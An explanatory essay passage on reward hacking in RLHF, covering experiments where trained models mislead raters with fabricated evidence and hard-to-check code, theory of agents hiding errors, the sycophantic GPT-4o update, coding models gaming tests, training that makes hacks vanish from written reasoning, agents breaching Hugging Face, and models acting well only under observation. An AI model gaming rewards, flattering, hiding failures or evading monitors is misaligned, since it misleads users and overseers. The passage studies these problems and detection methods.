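In the second task, a model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated human checking. In a pilot study, people had tested each program with 2.4 simple cases on average, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this rule and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

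The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
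|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters had not become careless.

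The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so the students relied on tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, even though the model had never seen them.

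When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Raters would presumably have caught more errors with more time, though the study did not test this. But their time limits were long compared with the three to five seconds that the 2017 contractors spent on a pair of clips. Wen and colleagues also note that much of the feedback used to train and rank chatbots comes from untrained people who spend about a minute.

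#### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes the evidence that a rater needs is not there to check. A user may see an assistant's answer but not the web pages it read or the commands it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. They kept the 2017 formula but replaced the total reward of each clip with the rater's estimate of it:

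P(rater prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(E₂ − E₁)),

where E₁ and E₂ are the average totals the rater would expect, given what was visible in each clip. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns these estimates, and the policy learns to maximise them.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −2, or −3 if the agent hides the error, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees no message does not know whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater thinks a hidden failure has probability p, the rater values the empty log at −3p and a visible error message at −2. The agent therefore gets a higher rating for hiding errors whenever p is below two thirds. A fairly trusting rater, who puts p at 0.1, would train the agent to hide every failure.

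If suspicious raters assume that an agent did nothing unless it reports its work, the agent instead learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation. The policy looks better to raters than a truly best policy does, and they overestimate its return by more. They call the second overjustification, in which raters underestimate the policy's return by less than they underestimate the best policy's, but its true return is lower. Their theorem applies when each situation always looks the same to the rater. A policy that looks best to the raters but is not must then show at least one of the two behaviours, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best to them. The result also covers DPO.

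The theorem shows what training rewards but doesn't measure how often real models behave this way. It also suggests two kinds of remedy. One is to change what raters can see, which is why the white lines in OpenAI's robot-hand task worked. The other is to have the software take into account what the rater knows. In four small tests, this second approach produced the best policy three times, but the researchers had to know the rater's beliefs exactly. In some cases, two different goals would lead the rater to give identical answers, so no amount of data can tell them apart.

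### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Raters can also reward the wrong thing even when they see everything that matters. In 2018, contractors cared more about Pong agents hitting the ball than scoring. With chatbots, a common example is rewarding sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

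The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.2 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.66, if thumbs have 20% of the weight, but the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60, if they have 50%.

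OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. That response could not reveal the problem, because the model had been trained to win the same kind of approval. The evaluation of OpenAI's copying summariser in 2019 had a similar flaw. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

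The thumbs data are a likely but unproven cause. The update combined several changes, including new data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test with only the thumbs reward removed. With millions of people using the model, users noticed the failure in about two days. The fabricated evidence in Wen's experiment would have been much harder for them to notice.

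### Do automatic checks solve the problem?

Training on mathematics and code is appealing in large part because a program can check the output, for example by running test cases. Flattery doesn't affect the result, and there is no reward model that could extrapolate badly. But a policy can still pass the check without doing the task, as OpenAI's boat did in CoastRunners when it circled the lagoon for points instead of finishing the race.

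How easily a model can cheat depends on how its output is checked. A model that has to produce the right number for a mathematics problem has few ways to cheat. Programs are harder to check, because a few test cases cover only part of what a program should do. In Wen's programming experiment, for example, the reward was an automatic check that wrong programs could pass. A model with access to the test files may also be able to change them or copy out the expected results.

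Since late 2024, researchers have reported many cases of reasoning models gaming their tasks. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models learned to cheat in coding environments that the company used for real training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work with openly available models and programming-contest problems, and found consistent reward hacking across a range of models and settings. In both studies, researchers first told the models about possible cheats, through prompts or extra training documents. The results therefore show that training reinforces cheating once a model knows how, but they are weaker evidence of how often models discover it for themselves.

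#### Training on written reasoning at Google

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so engineers can read it for signs of cheating, which was not possible with the 2017 systems. But penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut may teach it to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that graded the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests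 that grading the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

If those features fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An engineer searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. Because the grader could see the reasoning, training made hacking less visible without making it less common, as Lang's theory would predict. This result came from one small run, unconnected with any released model.

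A KL penalty can have a similar effect. In the UK institute's study, models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This is probably because the penalty favours text the starting model would have written, and that model's reasoning was mostly about solving problems.

### Where the comparison with Atari breaks down

The Pong agent that rallied forever repeated whatever had earned reward, which did not require any knowledge of the reward model. Most of the failures above, including the flattery and the tangled programs, probably arose the same way. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

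Some recent models respond to information about how they will be graded. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success earns points. An Atari agent could not be tested this way because it received only four screen images at a time. Such a language model may behave well in every test it recognises as supervised, so good results in those tests are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

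Language models can also act far outside the task. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

Another difference is that learning to cheat on one task may change how a language model behaves on others. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises the evidence. In Anthropic's 2025 study, models that had learned to cheat on code also attempted sabotage, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than they were. The UK institute's models showed such behaviour on some tests, but not reliably. The effect evidently depends on the model and the training. Anthropic prevented it in several ways, including more varied RLHF safety training.

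Engineers also have ways to detect reward hacking from signals inside a model. Goodfire found a distinct signal in models while they were reward hacking and built detectors for it. Wen and colleagues tried a similar technique in 2024. Their detector almost perfectly identified a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programs from their own experiment. A model that has merely learned to write convincing wrong answers may have no internal signal that marks them as wrong.

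OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models may be far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report described in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026). Cheating is hard to measure because both people and language models miss cases of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore planted loopholes in a set of programming tasks so that software could automatically detect when a model used one. The tasks also test whether a warning in the prompt prevents only the cheats it describes or others as well.
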